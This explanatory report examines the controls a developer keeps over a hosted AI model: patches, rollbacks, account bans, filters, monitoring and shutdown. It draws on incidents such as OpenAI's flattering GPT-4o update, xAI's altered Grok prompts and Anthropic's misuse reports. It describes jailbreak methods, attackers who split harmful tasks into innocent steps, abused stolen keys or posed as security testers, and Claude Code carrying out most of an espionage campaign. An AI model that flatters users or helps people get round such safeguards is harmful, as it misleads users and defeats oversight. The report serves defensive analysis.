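# The separate powers a developer holds over a hosted AI model: patching, user cutoff, content filtering and global shutdown

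## What a developer controls when it hosts a model

A hosted model is an AI model that runs on servers belonging to its developer or to a cloud company that works with the developer. Users send requests over the internet and receive answers, but they don't receive the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model. OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude were released as hosted models. Other developers release open-weight models, such as Meta's Llama 2, whose weights anyone can download.

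A developer that hosts a model can still change it after release, refuse service to certain customers, block particular requests and answers, or switch the model off for everybody. A developer that publishes the weights loses all of these powers over the copies other people download. The powers act at different points in the service and have different requirements, although people debating hosting often treat them as a package.

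### The path of a request

Suppose an engineer types a question into a coding assistant, an application that a small company has built on top of a hosted model. Her login script keeps failing and she wants to know why. The application forwards her question to the host's servers, where on a typical commercial service it passes through six steps. (Hosts differ in the order, and some run steps in parallel.)

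The server first matches the request to a customer record and checks whether the account is in good standing, how much it has used the service, and perhaps where the request comes from. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft set up in 2023, lists identity verification, tiers of access and geographic restrictions among the controls that its members use or study. In the engineer's case, the account belongs to the company behind the coding assistant, so the host may know nothing about her.

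Next, the server puts a system prompt in front of her question. The system prompt contains standing instructions from the host or the application's maker, for example to answer only questions about code. The engineer usually does not see it.

An input filter then examines the text. It is normally a classifier, a smaller program that labels a request or an answer as allowed or not. Microsoft, which sells access to OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service, filters both prompts and answers in real time according to set thresholds. Its text filters cover hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. Microsoft trained and tested them in eight languages and warns that quality may vary in others.

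If the question gets past the filter, the model computes an answer. Training has shaped how it responds, including which requests it refuses. Some hosts also run probes at this step, which are very simple classifiers that look for suspicious patterns in the model's intermediate calculations and add little time or computation. If the model can act as an agent, running code or browsing the web, further permissions determine which of those actions the server will carry out.

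An output filter checks the answer, often while the model is still producing it, and can stop it partway. The server then writes a log. Software, and sometimes people, later review these logs for patterns that no single request would reveal.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists similar places where a host can monitor and intervene, and adds the hardware and the model's chain of thought (the reasoning text that some models write before answering). It cautions that all these safeguards are imperfect, especially against attacks designed to defeat them.

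### The four powers, and monitoring

Patching means changing a model or the software around it after release, including going back to an earlier version. It mainly changes the weights, at the fourth step, but a new system prompt or a retrained filter is a patch too. If the engineer noticed a patch, she would see it as a change in how the assistant behaves.

User cutoff means refusing service to chosen people, firms or countries while still serving others. The developer does this at the account check, before examining the contents of a request.

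Content filtering means blocking or altering particular requests or answers, whoever the user is, and it acts at the input and output filters. To the engineer, a block by a filter may look identical to a refusal by the model itself. But a refusal comes from the weights, so a developer that wants to change it has to patch the model. A filter is a separate program that the developer can adjust in an afternoon without changing the model.

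Global shutdown means ending service for every user at once. The host can do this by rejecting all requests, removing the model from the servers, or cutting the servers' power. An account check that rejects every user is therefore a global shutdown, even though it uses the same mechanism as a user cutoff. The definitions depend on whom or what a measure affects, not on which component carries it out.

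Monitoring means recording and examining use of the model. It changes nothing for the user by itself, but it helps the developer decide where to use its other powers. The Frontier Model Forum points out that a malicious user can get past a classifier by splitting a harmful task into innocent-looking steps or spreading it over several accounts, and that logs let a developer find such patterns afterwards. On Azure, Microsoft classifies content, looks for patterns of abuse across a customer's use and lets authorised employees review flagged material. If abusive behaviour crosses a threshold, Microsoft sends a notification and takes action. Some customers can get approval for modified monitoring without the human review, so the filters can run without full monitoring.

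Some of these powers need much more monitoring than others. A developer can shut a model down knowing only that something has gone wrong, but it must identify the right customer before cutting them off.

### An early list of corrections

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) appears to contain the first detailed public list of what a developer can do to a hosted model once an incident has begun. The three worked at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy and borrowed their framework from cybersecurity, where teams prepare for a breach, watch for it, act, and then recover. Monitoring is a separate stage from the corrections.

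A few months before O'Brien and colleagues published their list, *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023), by Toby Shevlane and colleagues, included an appendix of nine variables that a developer could adjust in light of safety tests, among them the number of users, access to tools and the degree of moderation. It treats these as deployment settings. O'Brien and colleagues turned them into emergency measures and arranged twenty such measures in five groups. The table lists each measure beside the nearest of the four powers.

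| Group | Measures | Nearest power |
|---|---|---|
| User-based restrictions | Blocklists; allowlists | User cutoff |
| Access frequency limits | Caps on the model's function calls, on prompts, on end users, on applications | No clean match |
| Capability or feature restrictions | Output filtering | Content filtering |
| | Removal of dangerous capabilities; shorter context windows (less text in view at once); session resets; limits on fine-tuning, on autonomy and on planning across many users | Patching |
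| Use case restrictions | Ban on high-stakes applications | User cutoff, as the penalty |
| | Narrower versions of the model | Patching |
| | Limits on tools | No clean match |
| Shutdown | Removal from the market; powering off; decommissioning | Global shutdown |
| | Moratorium on redeployment | A condition on ending a global shutdown |

Frequency limits don't fit neatly among these four powers because their effect depends on the number chosen and on who is subject to it. A cap of one prompt a day on a single account is effectively a user cutoff, and the same cap on everyone comes close to a global shutdown. A cap can also limit capability. In one of the paper's invented scenarios, a company raises the number of prompts it allows per hour, and agents that used to stall a few minutes into each hour become practical. Some people use them to destabilise a small country's government. The company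 restores the old cap for everyone except customers it had approved in advance, and lifts it several months later. Changing the cap changes what people can do with the model, even though the company doesn't have to alter the model or read its answers to apply it.

Limits on tools are hard to classify for another reason. Taking away a model's web access is formally a patch, since it changes the software around the model. But a host can do this customer by customer, like a cutoff, and often does it to prevent particular harmful acts, like a filter. The engineer's assistant might still be able to explain her script but no longer run it.

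The taxonomy has no separate group for patching. Parts of it appear under capability restrictions, under remediation after an incident, and in the suggestion that customers fall back on an earlier model. O'Brien and colleagues grouped measures by what a response team might use, which is reasonable for an emergency manual but less useful for asking which measures a developer could do without. That question requires separating output filtering from capability removal, because filtering involves scanning people's messages as they pass and removing a capability does not.

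### Structured access and the dispute over it

The case for keeping such powers goes back to Toby Shevlane's *Structured access* (2022). Shevlane proposed that developers offer "controlled, arm's length interactions" with their systems instead of choosing between secrecy and open publication. The aim was to let people use safe capabilities while keeping dangerous ones from spreading widely. For this to work, the developer must limit how people use the system and stop them from getting around those limits by modifying or reverse-engineering it. Hosting helps with both, because users who never hold the weights cannot modify them.

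Later writers have built on the argument. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, list the host's powers to monitor, throttle, revoke, patch and retire. They oppose publishing the weights of the most capable models because the developer loses all of these powers over every downloaded copy. O'Brien and colleagues likewise treat control over access as the precondition for all their other recommendations.

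The same features can be risks for someone who depends on the service. Shevlane had already responded to the objection that structured access centralises power. Toh and Jain want restrictions on frontier models, but they count less dependence on a few providers among the benefits of open weights. O'Brien and colleagues warn that a shutdown could break customers' applications and, in some industries, lead to loss of life. The June 2026 suspension of Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, showed that users can lose access to a hosted model.

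People describe the powers a developer holds over a hosted model as both a safety asset and a hazard. Both descriptions can be true if they apply to different powers. For example, a developer can use a filter to block a request for a viral genome, and it can use a cutoff to end a whole country's access. Whether it can keep the filter without the cutoff depends partly on engineering and partly on what someone could do by misusing each power.

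### Five questions about each power

Five questions distinguish these powers. The first is whom or what each power can single out. A filter can target a topic and a blocklist can target an account, but both are often less precise than they seem. O'Brien and colleagues note that people who reach a model through someone else's application are harder to identify than paying customers. If a host blocks the coding assistant's account because one of its users is writing malware, the engineer with the broken login script also loses service.

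Some uses of these powers are easier for the affected person to see than others. A closed account is obvious to its owner, though the reason may not be. Le (2026), a customer writing on Microsoft's support forum, reported being unable to deploy any model for several days after a warning about suspicious activity. A moderator later explained that automated abuse detection had temporarily blocked his resource. An altered system prompt or a patched model may leave no visible trace. Secrecy is sometimes defensible. O'Brien and colleagues observe that defenders may not want an attacker to know they have caught him. But secrecy also makes mistakes and abuses harder to contest. Users can do little to check even which model is answering, and *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) counts a host that lies about the model it is running among the threats that oversight has to deal with.

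The powers also differ in how quickly a host can undo them. A host can restore an account or relax a filter in minutes, if anyone with the authority takes up the case. The taxonomy's shutdown entries range from pulling a model from the market, which the host can reverse, to decommissioning, which may include destroying data and equipment. For the person affected, the delay in getting a decision can matter more than the technical step, as Le's days of waiting suggest.

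How much a power intrudes on users it isn't used against depends on the information it requires. Filtering requires the host to process the content of every message, but not to know who sent it. Cutting off a particular person requires some form of identification for every user, because otherwise that person can open another account. Global shutdown requires neither message content nor identification. Ansari adds that monitoring individual requests affects privacy in a way that monitoring a training run does not, and that the law on the subject is less developed than the technology.

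Most large deployments run on computers that cloud companies own, and O'Brien and colleagues propose that those companies help detect harmful use and enforce shutdowns, with a direct line to law enforcement. They also discuss letting several people inside a company trigger a correction, much as any worker on a Toyota production line can pull a cord to stop it. Such arrangements make it more likely that somebody acts in an emergency, but they also add to the number of people who can restrict a model or shut it down for some other reason, or whom a government can press to do so. A developer can refuse an order to cut off a list of individuals, and may or may not win. If it has never collected the means of telling its users apart, it cannot carry out that order, although it could still comply with a demand to shut the model down for everyone.

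## Changing the model after release: patches and rollbacks

Developers patch hosted models routinely, and only sometimes to fix a problem. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company released five major updates to GPT-4o in the year after the model joined ChatGPT in May 2024, mostly to adjust its personality and helpfulness. OpenAI replaced the model on its servers each time, so users got the new version with their next question and had nothing to install.

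### Five kinds of change

The quickest patch is an edit to the system prompt, which is ordinary text that someone with access can rewrite. The new wording takes effect as soon as the server loads it, and users notice the change only through the model's answers. The main risk is that an instruction written with certain conversations in mind also applies to all the others, where it may not fit.

Adding a new filter rule takes from minutes to about a day. Blocking a particular phrase takes minutes, but retraining the classifier takes longer because the developer first needs examples of what the filter missed. Anthropic used a classifier update to end the Fable 5 suspension. The users who notice an update are those whose requests the filter now blocks, and some of those requests will be harmless. A faulty update can also let attackers get past the filter. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026),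 a paper on filters for deployed models, describes bugs in the surrounding software that themselves worked as jailbreaks, and recommends testing the whole system from end to end.

Routing means sending a request to a different model from the one that would otherwise answer it. If the other model is already running, the host only has to change its settings, and it can do so for a fraction of requests at a time. Few people can see when this happens. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, studied nine developers and seven companies that host other developers' models, and none disclosed in its responses which route a request had taken. Routing can go wrong even when the address that customers' software calls stays the same. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), a paper on managing such updates, cites routing errors that affected up to 16% of requests and a separate fault that inserted stray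 characters into answers.

A rollback restores an earlier version of the model. The host must have kept that version and check that it still works with everything built since. The OpenAI rollback described below took about 24 hours. Users lose the good parts of the withdrawn update along with the bad, and those who liked or relied on the newer behaviour notice the change.

Further training is the slowest way to change a released model. OpenAI starts with a base model, trains it on examples of ideal responses and then adjusts it by reinforcement learning. In this stage, software scores the model's responses on several reward signals and changes the weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. The company then runs automated tests, lets experts try the model, checks its safety and gives it to a small number of users. It made five major updates in a year, or one every two to three months.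 Because training changes the weights, it can alter behaviour that nobody was trying to change.

A one-line edit to a chatbot's system prompt affects as many conversations as a patch that took months of training, and far fewer people may handle it before release.

### OpenAI's flattering update, April 2025

OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive decisions. This worried OpenAI partly because many people had begun asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. By Sunday, the company could tell from user feedback and internal signals that something was wrong. Late that night it edited the system prompt to reduce the damage, and on Monday 28 April it started the rollback.

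The fault came from training. The update had added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings users give in ChatGPT, which can favour agreeable answers, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change looked helpful separately, but that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

OpenAI tested the new version before release. The automated tests generally looked good, and the users who tried it seemed to like it, but none of the tests that decided the release measured flattery. Some of the expert testers reported that the model felt slightly off, and the company released it anyway. It made no announcement because it expected the change to be subtle. In its first post on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week and conceded that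 a single default personality could not suit them all.

Fortune (2025) reported that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have tricked the updated model into revealing its system prompt, and to have compared it with the prompt used after the rollback. He pointed to wording changes that could have encouraged flattery. But OpenAI attributed the flattery to the reward signals, which a comparison of prompts could not have revealed.

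### Grok's instructions, May and July 2025

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, runs a version of its chatbot Grok that replies to posts on the social network X. At about 3:15 in the morning, Pacific time, on 14 May 2025, someone changed this bot's system prompt so that it would give a specific response on a political topic. People who asked about ordinary matters, such as business software, got remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa. VentureBeat reprinted xAI's statement, which called the change unauthorised and admitted that whoever made it had got round the company's review of prompt edits. xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts from then on and to have staff monitoring its answers around the clock. It did not name the person responsible.

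xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change in February, when Grok briefly censored certain sources, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*.

Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation of the July episode. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, xAI changed code that feeds into the bot, which restored a set of outdated instructions. xAI later traced the trouble to a few lines that instructed Grok not to worry about offending the politically correct, to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and to keep its replies engaging. When the post was extremist, the reply tended to be too. Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the bot. The company then removed the old code, restructured the system and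 published the new prompt.

Old code may not have been the only cause. Czopek (2025), in the PolitiFact fact-checking article *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, noted that over the 4 July weekend xAI had added a line to Grok's public prompt telling it to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". Outsiders can't tell how much each change contributed.

In all these episodes, the developer introduced the fault and repaired it by the same means. In May, both were changes to the prompt. In April, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o's weights for all users, then restored the earlier ones. A developer that gave up the ability to replace a live model would have spared its users the flattering GPT-4o, but it would also be stuck with any flaw present at release. Stricter review might have stopped the Grok edit of 14 May, which bypassed the review process, but it helps less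 with faults like the GPT-4o update, which was reviewed and approved.

### Patching jailbreaks from a few examples

The best evidence for keeping a fast way to patch released models concerns jailbreaks. No defence so far has stopped all of them, so Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Rapid Response* that developers watch for new ones and block each type soon after it appears. The paper's experiment is old for this field, but later systems have much the same design.

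Peng and colleagues studied six known jailbreak methods. One hides a harmful request inside a task such as completing a table, another writes the request in a cipher, and a third steers the conversation towards a forbidden subject over several turns. They gave the defence a few successful attacks of each type, in some runs only one. A language model then wrote up to a thousand imitations in the same style but with different harmful goals. The researchers used these, mixed with harmless requests, to update the defence in five ways. They tested each on three models, including GPT-4o, behind an input filter.

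Retraining the filter worked best. After it had seen one example of each method, the success rate of new attacks of the same type fell by a factor of more than 240. For attacks that varied the method, such as using Morse code instead of a Caesar cipher, it fell by a factor of more than 15. Much of the improvement came from the imitations. Without them, 12% of attacks still succeeded on average, compared with about 1.3% with a thousand per method. Refusals of harmless requests rose only slightly, but the test probably understates the increase a little, because its harmless requests came from the same collection as those used in training.

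Peng and colleagues assumed in their experiment that a developer can recognise a successful jailbreak after the answer has gone out. Recognising it that late is good enough when each success does little harm. They concede that quick patching may be inadequate when a single answer can cause serious harm, because the patch would come too late.

More recent filters adapt faster, and one has done so in commercial use. In *AdaptiveGuard* (2025), a filter that learns from unfamiliar requests reached its best performance against some attacks after two update steps, compared with four to six for a standard filter. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the system that has updated the filter sold by Sangfor, a technology company in Shenzhen, since April 2026. Staff confirm that the live filter has missed something and supply at least 30 examples, which takes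 about two hours. Software then writes around 4,000 training examples, half of them harmless, checks them and retrains the filter. Each round takes 16 to 24 hours, compared with 40 to 90 when staff did it by hand.

Over two months the system closed 14 of 15 new gaps. The exception was an attack in a language that the models writing its examples handled badly. Some of the researchers work for Sangfor, and the comparison with manual work relies on the company's own experience. The hours also exclude the time before a threat was noticed. The software will release a new version even if it scores up to five points out of 100 lower on an earlier threat, so closing one gap may slightly reopen another.

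Sangfor's filter also learned to block content other than jailbreaks, including the new category "territorial-sovereignty misinformation". Its score on that category rose from below 25 out of 100 before the patch to about 99 afterwards, on a measure that counts both missed cases and wrongly blocked ones. The filter learned the category the same way it learned to block gambling tips, from examples that staff had approved. The procedure doesn't depend on the topic being dangerous, so a company or government could have a political subject blocked in about a day.

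### Pinned versions

Businesses that build on a hosted model can avoid some unwanted patches by pinning a version. Their software requests a dated name, such as gpt-5-2025-08-07, instead of a general name, such as gpt-5. The dated name refers to a snapshot that is supposed to stay the same, while the general name is an alias that the developer can point at a newer snapshot at any time. All nine developers in Abraham and Bucknall's study offered versioned names, but only five documented how to pin a snapshot, and only two published a list of which snapshot each alias currently meant. DeepSeek's alias deepseek-chat went through ten documented releases in nineteen months.

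A developer that offers a pinned version promises only to keep the model itself unchanged. It can still change the filters around the model, and all nine companies' usage policies covered the whole service rather than a particular version. Ordinary chatbot users can't pin a version. Seven of the developers ran both a chatbot and a service for programmers, and none of the seven disclosed which snapshot the chatbot was using. The engineer with the broken login script is in a similar position, because only the company behind her coding assistant can choose the version.

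Pinning also has a safety drawback. If a developer trains a vulnerability out of its model, customers who stay on the old snapshot keep the vulnerability, although a fix in a shared filter might still reach them.

Old versions of a model eventually become unavailable, on a date that depends on where the customer bought access. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own service on 20 April 2026, but Amazon's cloud service, Bedrock, listed it until 10 September. The developer Cohere withdrew a model in September 2025 that Bedrock kept until August 2026. Groq, which hosts other developers' models, automatically sends requests for some older model names to newer models, so customers get the change even if they do nothing.

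A customer who has pinned a model version can test a new one before switching to it. *Test Before You Deploy* recommends automatic checks that compare the new version with the customer's own safety and performance standards, and delay the switch until someone has reviewed any failure. The customer can delay only until the pinned version is retired, and must then move to the new version or to another supplier.

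### Changes that nobody notices

A patched model may lean towards a different opinion, leave out a subject or do a task less well, even if it refuses nothing and answers as fluently as before. Whoever makes the change doesn't need to identify individual users, since it applies to everyone. The motive may be purely commercial. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, mention that hosts might switch to lighter models at busy times or serve compressed copies to save money.

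Suppose a service has 500 million weekly users and one in a hundred asks about a disputed policy. If a patch raises the share of answers that favour one side from 50% to 55%, about 250,000 people a week get a different answer than they would have before. Each of them sees only one reply, and it looks reasonable.

Users can compare versions and complain, which worked in 2025 when the changes were glaring. OpenAI acted two days after it finished rolling out a flattering version of GPT-4o, and the July version of Grok lasted 16 hours. Complaints are a poor guide to changes that people enjoy or that agree with what they already think. People who tried the flattering GPT-4o before its release liked it, and feedback like theirs had helped to produce it.

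Comparing versions is also difficult. By a standard statistical calculation, a user who suspected the shift from 50% to 55% would need about 1,600 answers from each version to have an 80% chance of confirming it. Unless the old version was still available, the user would need to have saved its answers already. Contracts may also be an obstacle, since Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine developers had terms that forbid benchmarking or restrict competing uses broadly enough to discourage it.

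Automated tests can detect changes to a model far better than individual users can. Chauvin and colleagues sent models the single letter "x" and asked for one token, a word or piece of a word. Some services also supply log probabilities, which show how likely the model was to choose each of several candidate tokens. These numbers vary between identical requests, so the researchers averaged several requests and tested whether two sets of averages differed by more than chance would explain. On small open-weight models that they had deliberately altered, the method could detect as little as one step of further training. Checking a model every hour for a year would cost about 14 cents at the prices of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, compared with $146 and $332 for two older methods.

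The researchers then monitored 189 model services from ten providers for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. All but three involved open-weight models that companies were hosting for others, and they found none in OpenAI's 19 services. When they asked some of the providers about earlier suspected changes, two did not reply and two declined to give details.

The method has limited reach because only 23% of the services that the researchers could access through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log probabilities. Hosts can also obstruct it. In September 2025 OpenAI began refusing requests for fewer than 16 tokens from GPT-4.1 through OpenRouter, though not through its own service. A more important problem for anyone worried about manipulation is that the test cannot distinguish a new political slant from a change of graphics card. *Token-Efficient Change Detection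 in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a test that ordinary users can run without special access, but it also detects only whether the model's parameters have changed. Finding out what has changed still requires questioning both versions many times on the subject in doubt.

Developers could tell people when they change a model. Eight of the nine developers in Abraham and Bucknall's study published release notes, but these recorded new models and prices more reliably than changes in how existing models behaved, and only two developers flagged safety-relevant changes. No developer in the study gave outsiders a way to confirm that the model answering them was the one in its published safety tests.

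## Cutting off particular users

Unlike patching, cutting off a user requires a developer to know something about who is using the model. The developer must notice suspicious use, link it to an account, link the account to a person or firm, block the account, and recognise the same people if they return under another name. Each step can fail, and much of the public evidence on how comes from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers cases the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic chose notable cases, so they are a poor guide to how often each step fails.

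### From a suspicious request to a blocked account

Some misuse can't be seen in any single message. A Chinese app studio used Claude to play more than 4,700 invented people on a network of dating apps that the studio advertised as fully human. These personas talked to at least 25,000 people over two weeks in April 2026. The studio's system prompt looked like that of an ordinary role-play app, and neither the deception nor the way the studio made money from it was visible within a conversation. Misuse is even harder to detect when the host keeps no records. According to Anthropic, one way researchers at state-linked institutions evaded its controls was by abusing "zero data retention" arrangements, under which it doesn't store a customer's requests.

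A host links requests to accounts by API key, a secret string that the customer's software sends with every request, so anyone who steals a key looks like its owner. In spring 2026 a French-speaking hacktivist attacked European political parties, news media and think tanks for a month using only stolen keys, switching between them so that the attacks blended in with the owners' traffic. The hacker broke into at least 14 of 42 targets. Blocking a stolen key cuts off the thief, the key's owner and everyone who uses the owner's applications.

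The account holder can also be several steps removed from the person typing. According to Anthropic, the Chinese developer Moonshot AI used 5,380 fraudulent accounts to pass almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude over ten days, and presented the answers as coming from its Kimi model. One customer was analysing footage from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu to judge whether a particular person was behaving abnormally. Because that customer had never chosen to use Claude, the threat of a ban could not have deterred them.

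The host links an account to a person or firm through names, payment cards, phone numbers and internet addresses, all of which can be bought. Resellers known as proxy services open accounts in bulk with false identities and stolen cards, then rent access to people in countries that Anthropic doesn't serve. Anthropic can now demand proof of identity when it sees signs of abuse, and it bans accounts that fail the check. Criminals have found ways around such checks at other companies. One Russian-speaking group sent people to a copy of an identity-verification page that relayed everything to the real one, then took over the session after the victims had verified their identities.

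Successful attribution often depends on evidence from outside the account. Anthropic tied about 70 seemingly independent news sites to one French advertising agency because the sites shared hosting. A tip from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Russian mercenary group, led the company to an account producing propaganda for a radio station in the Central African Republic. Outsiders can check few of these attributions, and several of the firms Anthropic accuses are its competitors.

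Blocking takes seconds once the host has decided what to block. Deciding when to act is harder, because if one person runs several accounts, blocking the first warns them while the others still work.

After a ban, the host has to watch for the user's return. Anthropic reports that operators affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba used nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's reasoning as training data for their own models, a practice it calls illicit distillation. When Anthropic banned those accounts, the operators quickly moved their traffic to a second pool. Anthropic now tries to trace such accounts to an organisation and act against all of them together. It also builds detectors for the habits of groups it has already caught, which work until those habits change. A ban may be enough to stop someone with one account and one credit card, but it is a recurring expense for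 an organisation that buys accounts by the thousand.

### Blocklists and allowlists

All of this describes a blocklist, where the host serves everyone except the users it has identified as a problem. With an allowlist, the host serves only users it has approved. Errors in a blocklist usually let a dangerous user the host has not identified keep access until somebody notices, while errors in an allowlist usually keep out harmless people, and the host may never hear about it.

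Anthropic tried an allowlist in June 2026, when it released Claude Mythos 5 only to a small number of trusted partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive cybersecurity. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Mythos 5 shares its underlying model with Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic offered to the general public behind strict filters. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards. A team looking for vulnerabilities in its own software sends much the same requests as an attacker looking for them in someone else's. A filter can't tell the two apart from the text, but a person who has checked the organisation may be able to.

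Anthropic came to the same view about biology. One researcher used Claude to build an atlas of venom toxins, saying the aim was to find painkillers, but the atlas could also have been used to design paralysing agents. Another redesigned several toxins and told Claude to keep the descriptions in progress reports vague. Anthropic had built its biological filter to keep novices away from known weapons, so it let most of this work through. In May 2026 Anthropic banned the accounts for evading its regional restrictions, which was the rule it could enforce, although its concern was the research. It concluded that the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological capabilities was through programmes for trusted users.

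*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) describes a partial restriction at Anthropic. The company blocks clearly prohibited requests, such as those for ransomware, on its most capable models. Security professionals can still do riskier work that attackers also do, but they must go through a verification programme. The rest of the service stays open to anyone.

Allowlists make approved accounts worth stealing. In a scenario that O'Brien and colleagues invented, a company shutting down a dangerous model decides against leaving it on for approved customers because attackers could break into their accounts. Real attackers have tried something similar. A Russian-speaking group that used to rob hotel-booking platforms tricked an AI vendor's testing system into handing over its keys, then attacked roughly thirty AI companies in about four days. Its stated goal was to reach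 a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. According to Anthropic, the group tried more than a dozen routes and all of them failed. Apart from one case of distillation, none of the misuse in Anthropic's report involved Fable or Mythos models. That is encouraging, but Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had been out for less than three months when the reporting period ended.

An allowlist also gives more power to whoever decides who is on it. Anthropic has announced an extension of Glasswing to about 150 organisations in more than fifteen countries, a tiny fraction of the firms that write software. A small company like the one behind the engineer's coding assistant is unlikely to get a place. When US export controls interrupted both models in June, Anthropic restored Mythos 5 first to a set of US organisations, after the government had approved it. The host of an allowlisted model already knows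 its customers by name and country, so it can easily select among them this way.

### What the bans have stopped

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected an espionage campaign by GTG-1002, its label for a group it judged to be sponsored by the Chinese state. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, against about 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The operators told the model that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences. Their software broke each attack into small tasks that looked innocent on their own. Claude did an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work. In one sequence the model spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, and a person spent two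 to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving the attack.

Anthropic eventually detected the activity because it was so persistent. Over the next ten days it mapped the operation, banned accounts as it found them, and warned the organisations affected. By then the group had broken into a handful of targets. In one database theft that Anthropic describes, Claude extracted password data, created a hidden account for later use and downloaded the results. Evidence also suggested that the operators had handed lasting access to other teams. Banning the operators' Claude accounts would not remove the hidden account or any access they had passed on.

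The bans may have spared some of the remaining targets. It is hard to say how many, because the attackers had other problems, including passwords reported by Claude that did not work. Part of the benefit came from monitoring rather than the cutoff. Anthropic could have warned the victims, informed the authorities and improved its classifiers without banning anybody. A ban also has a drawback, because the host can no longer watch what the user does next.

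Anthropic acted earlier against the advertising agency with the 70 news sites, removing its account before the network had built a real audience. The agency had published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, supported by more than 250 fake commenting accounts, and was tailoring its politics to whoever paid. But Anthropic observes that influence operations often fail to find an audience, so this network might have failed anyway.

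OpenAI has published similar reports since February 2024. In October 2025 it said it had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks, and that most attackers were using AI to speed up old methods. Anthropic's most detailed figures come from Guru and colleagues, who studied 832 accounts the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They scored each account on factors including how much the model had helped and how much harm could follow. The share rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of that period to 56% in the second. The researchers say better detection may explain part of the rise.

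Such numbers are easy to overinterpret. The 832 were a subset of the accounts that Anthropic banned for this reason, chosen because investigators knew enough to classify their methods. One organisation can also hold enough accounts to dominate a yearly total. The first pool that Alibaba's operators used was about six times as large as the whole sample. A rise could mean more misuse, better detection, or the same people signing up again. The figures also omit misusers who weren't caught and harmless customers banned by mistake.

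Above all, ban totals don't show where banned users went. GTG-1002 relied overwhelmingly on ordinary open-source hacking tools, which it connected with its own software, and nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that only Claude could have run them. Anthropic sees only what happens on Claude. It did see one group change models, though because of a filter rather than a ban. Zhipu, another Chinese developer, was trying to extract cyber skills from Fable and gave up because the safeguards spoiled its results. Its employees moved to Claude Opus 4.6 and to another American company's leading model because they thought the safeguards there were weaker. Anthropic could see this because part of the work stayed on Claude. If Zhipu had moved entirely to an open-weight model, Anthropic could no longer have seen what it was doing.

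### Cutoffs for ownership and rivalry

A developer can cut off users because of who owns them, as well as for what they do with the model. Anthropic's terms excluded customers in China and some other countries, but Chinese companies were getting access through subsidiaries abroad. On 4 September 2025, Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) extended the ban to any organisation whose ownership puts it under the control of an excluded jurisdiction, wherever it operates. That includes any entity more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in such a jurisdiction. A Singapore software firm could therefore lose access to Claude when a Chinese investor raises its stake from 49% to 51%, even if the firm uses the model exactly as before.

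Anthropic gave two reasons for the policy. The first was that Chinese law can compel companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, whatever their staff would prefer. The second was that these companies might use Claude to advance their own models through distillation and compete with firms in the United States and allied countries. An American developer with a Chinese rival has a commercial as well as a national interest in preventing this. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Clamps Down on AI Services for Chinese-Owned Firms* (2025) mentions the policy alongside chief executive Dario Amodei's public support for technological sanctions on China. TRT World's *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns* (2025) estimates the possible effect on revenue in the hundreds of millions and describes the policy as the first public move by a major US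 AI firm to block customers based on foreign ownership.

The rule was easiest to enforce against companies that were open about their owners, and firms that obeyed it lost access to Claude. Within a year Anthropic was reporting that several of China's best-known AI companies were running distillation campaigns through thousands of accounts under false names. By Anthropic's count, Alibaba's operators made over 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July 2026. Anthropic could still use the rule to ban accounts whose conduct was hard to judge, as with the toxin researchers.

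OpenAI's dispute with Cursor concerned a single customer. Cursor, a popular coding tool, let users choose among models from several developers. Shah and Kalia reported for Reuters that Elon Musk's SpaceX agreed in June 2026 to buy the startup behind Cursor for $60 billion in stock and completed the purchase in August. By then SpaceX also owned xAI, which competes with OpenAI.

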